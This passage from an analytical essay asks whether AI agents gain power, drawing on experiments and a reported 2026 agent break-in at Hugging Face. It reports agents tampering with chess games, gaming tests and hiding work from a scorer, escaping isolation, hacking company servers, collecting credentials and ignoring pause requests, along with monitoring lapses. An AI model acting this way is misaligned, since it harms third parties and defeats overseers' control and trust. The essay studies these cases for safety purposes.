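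The operator reply is most convincing where people with good tools still make the important decisions and have time to make them well. It offers much less reassurance about an agent that acts alone. In 90-minute chess games, operators remained useful for perhaps fifteen years after the match in León, then lost their role without any engine acting to displace them.

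## What have AI agents done once they could act outside their task?

Another part of the main objection to the argument from narrow cases is that chess engines and AlphaFold had no way to act outside their task. Most agents built on language models can, because developers give them tools for running programs, reading files and using other computers. By the end of 2026, experiments and accidents had produced a good deal of evidence about what agents do with these tools.

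If the objection is right, an agent pursuing a goal should sometimes use options that no chess engine ever had. Using them would give it much power only if it kept what it gained and nobody could stop it.

### Winning at chess by other means

Stockfish can only choose legal moves. In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, told language models to beat Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. The models had almost no chance of winning by playing chess, and some of them tampered with the game instead.

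Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) reports that two models tried to cheat at chess without any hint to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before acting, tried 37% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 tried 11% of the time. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

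Two models without this reasoning training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost never cheated until the researchers changed the prompt to suggest that normal play would fail. The two models then cheated more than two-thirds of the time, according to Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*. Describing Stockfish as "powerful" also increased cheating. The version of o1 that OpenAI eventually released did not cheat.

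Palisade had suspected that reasoning training makes models pursue goals more relentlessly, and found a larger effect when it repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found the same pattern outside chess. It tested models on eight kinds of task in which they could score well in ways the designers had not intended. Every model did so at a noticeable rate in most of these tasks. Reasoning training raised the rate substantially, while letting a model reason for longer raised it only a little.

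Some readers objected that the chess experiment did not show cheating. The prompt told the models to win, they argued, and a person given the same instructions and a hopeless position might also conclude that the researchers wanted a workaround. One of the researchers replied that chess has well-known rules and that most models did not tamper with the game under the standard prompt.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the ambiguity. The context of each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but the task also includes an opportunity to cheat. In the board-game tasks, the agent plays chess or Go against another model from a favourable position, so it has a fair chance of winning honestly. Trying to get help from a game engine counts as cheating.

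| Agent | Cheated in chess and Go | Average over ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Good behaviour in one kind of task did not carry over to others. DeepSeek V4 Pro never used a chess engine for help but tried to cheat in every writing task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of games and in all its office work.

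Small changes in the set-up also affected how often agents cheated. When GPT-6 Astra ran on general-purpose agent software instead of OpenAI's own, its cheating rate in the board games rose from 25% to 57.5%. Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14% after a similar switch. Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine that had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence of the instructions to ask agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players.

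The comparison with Stockfish is not quite fair, because Stockfish plays too well to need to cheat. But even if it were certain to lose, it would not tamper with the game, because it searches only over chess moves. This supports the earlier estimate of a 0.99 probability that narrow systems would gain no power even if a superhuman general agent would.

The agents that tampered won nothing except a result in a test, and they lost their access when the test ended.

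### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents went much further and attacked a real company. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To prove that it had broken into a program, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers, without internet access or any approved way to contact each other. It also left out many of the safeguards that its public products have, because it wanted to measure the agents' full abilities.

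METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did after they got out of this isolation. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

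The agents were apparently only trying to get the flags for their tasks. Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks before the incident, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary of the full report that the agents found a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours.

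But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their effort making their answers look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score" (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

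These agents had a model of the people and systems around them, which no chess engine has. They were capable enough to break into a well-known technology company, but an important part of their model was wrong, and they were mistaken about why they needed to break in.

### What the agents gained

Over a few days, the agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details for internal systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets and one database among what they accessed. Hugging Face found no sign that they had made unauthorised changes to software it released. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of its research computers.

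The agents took access nobody had given them, which reduced their handicap. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their tasks and began collecting access, information and login details because these might help the group. This closely resembles the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

The agents worked as a group, with some looking for weaknesses while others coordinated. METR estimates that one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own task so the others could learn something. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were using the same method within hours.

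Agents in the group also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. One wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems and stopped, but continued after another agent sent it the word "GO". Others read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

OpenAI's account does not mention the agents keeping any money, copy of a model or lasting access. Activity fell on 12 July when many of their runs ended together, and the investigators do not know why. OpenAI stopped the remaining runs after a security alert on 19 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model responsible. The agents do not seem to have planned for any of this. Greenblatt says they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and most of their attempts to hide what they had done were aimed at the scorer.

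People did not have the situation under control. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, engineers rebuilt the system that the agents had been using for messages and restarted the tests, and the agents were soon in contact again.

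Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, and discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI also gives evidence that ordinary precautions would have helped. It already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on this evaluation. The system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later test, giving the model the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product reduced its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

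Being able to switch off an agent protects people only if they know when to do it. Sceptics can fairly say that these agents succeeded against weak supervision and that better supervision was available. But the company that failed to use it was one of the best-informed in the world about what its models could do.

The evidence has limits. The outside investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and examined dates that OpenAI chose. The records were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read much of them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The main facts are still well supported, because Hugging Face investigated separately and recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents under investigation.

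### How institutions responded

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for its results, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. When monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task seems broken or impossible.

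METR wants outsiders to investigate such incidents routinely. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they worked together, and whether the developer's fixes address the real causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

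California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). If the suit succeeds, a developer would have to pay for some of the harm its agents do to others, which would give companies a stronger reason to be cautious.

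OpenAI could halt its training, lock away a model and change its rules, and a state could take the company to court. The agents did not have this kind of power, and none of them could prevent these responses. But the pause in training was temporary, and it came at what OpenAI calls significant cost. In November the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level it had not given to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in.

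OpenAI considers a model Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The public version has safeguards against such use. The company had already said in August it could not rule out this level for its coming Astra model, which was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

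### A hardened network in fifteen hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could do without those safeguards. AISI builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder network.

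AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, with help from a security firm. Earlier networks had contained a deliberate weak path for models to find. This one had none, and followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
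|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 74% or higher. The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

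The low price may matter as much as the success rate, because an attacker who can afford many attempts doesn't need to succeed every time. At $168 an attempt, somebody could attack a hundred such networks for about $17,000.

However, the test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. In a report on earlier tests, AISI explains that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice an intruder after two hours and disconnect it, so it couldn't use the other thirteen hours.

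The best evidence on whether agents can avoid being noticed is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the security company Irregular compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate at finding and exploiting weaknesses rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but on tasks that required avoiding detection, the score only rose from 51% to 52%. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

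These agents had become much better at breaking in but no better at staying hidden, which is encouraging for defenders who watch their networks closely. But at OpenAI in July, agents that were not trying very hard to hide from people went unrecognised for more than a week.

### Running a shop and doing paid work

An agent could also gain resources legally, by earning money. Several experiments have tested this, with much less impressive results.

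In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. It lost money over about a month. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly avoided losses, although customers could still persuade them to make bad deals.

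Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which makes it easier to compare models. In the second edition, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

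The prompt told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their balance. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In a version with competing machines, it arranged to fix prices. As in the chess experiments, an agent with a wider choice of actions found some that its makers would not have wanted.

The Remote Labor Index (2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, including design, video and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours each on average. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept.

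All these models are considerably older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer ones would very probably do better, so results from agents of 2025 and early 2026 are weak evidence about the limits of later ones. Still, agents might learn to break into computers before they learn to run a business, because hacking, like mathematics, gives quick and clear feedback, while a shopkeeper may wait months to find out whether a low price won loyal customers or just lost money.

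None of the agents kept what it earned. The shop's takings belonged to a company, the vending machine's profits existed only in a simulation, and Preseen's forecasting system made money for its owners. An agent has no legal right to property, so it can build up wealth only if its owner lets it, a person agrees to hold the money for it, or it hides the money. The agents in these experiments never got far enough to try any of these options.

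### Are intelligence and power different things?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, suggests why agents could be brilliant at technical work and still gain little. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. When somebody pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, Patel realised that he had defined power instead.

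If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent; physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel thinks games such as Go mislead people because they reward strategic reasoning by design. In the real world, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

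Patel accepts that an AI could seek power and that a machine could have a politician's skills. But developers currently make AI more capable by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong connection between those tasks and power. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power leads to a similar conclusion.

Readers replied that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Someone with an IQ of 70 would be unlikely to become president. Power also requires charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks, so the people at the very top usually have an unusual combination of traits.

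The fact that physicists don't run the world is compatible with intelligence being a substantial help in gaining power. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4, a made-up figure. The most powerful person among 3.5 million would be about five standard deviations above average in power, but we should expect that person to be only 0.4 × 5 = 2 standard deviations above average in intelligence. About one person in 44 reaches that level, so about 80,000 of the 3.5 million would be more intelligent than the most powerful person.

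The same calculation favours Patel when run in the other direction. The expected power of the most intelligent of the 3.5 million is only two standard deviations above average. But the calculation is based on the narrow range of intelligence among people, and nobody knows whether the relationship between intelligence and power would hold for a system far outside that range. One reader suggested that the gap between humans and lions might be a better guide than the gaps between humans.

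Other replies concern groups. Patel himself cites the economist Garett Jones, who says that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income, but a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel concludes that AI is more likely to prevail through automated firms that outcompete everyone else than through a single system that outwits them.

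Several readers agreed that groups are the right comparison and found that comparison more worrying. People need years to build trust and institutions, while one AI model can run as thousands of copies that share what they learn. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that human abilities are spread across different people, so a great physicist may understand little about politics. An AI could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social sense, and every copy would have both.

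The attack on Hugging Face came two months after Patel's essay and supports part of each side's case. The agents took control of other people's computers through skill and cooperation, although they had no authority and nobody trusted them. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour, including searching for hidden files and testing the limits of tools. Training for technical tasks can therefore unintentionally produce habits that are useful for gaining power.

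But the agents were not well coordinated, even though most were copies of the same model. They misled and obstructed each other, and some refused to help. They also lost everything once the people with authority over the machines acted. To keep their gains, they would have needed what Patel describes: people willing to supply them with electricity, money and legal protection, or at least unwilling to cut them off.

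An automated firm could have customers, contracts and a bank account from the start, and courts would protect its property. Nobody would have to break into anything. One reader thought a superintelligent AI might find it easiest to gain power unchecked inside a firm. A government could still close such a firm down, but it would lose whatever the firm had been supplying.
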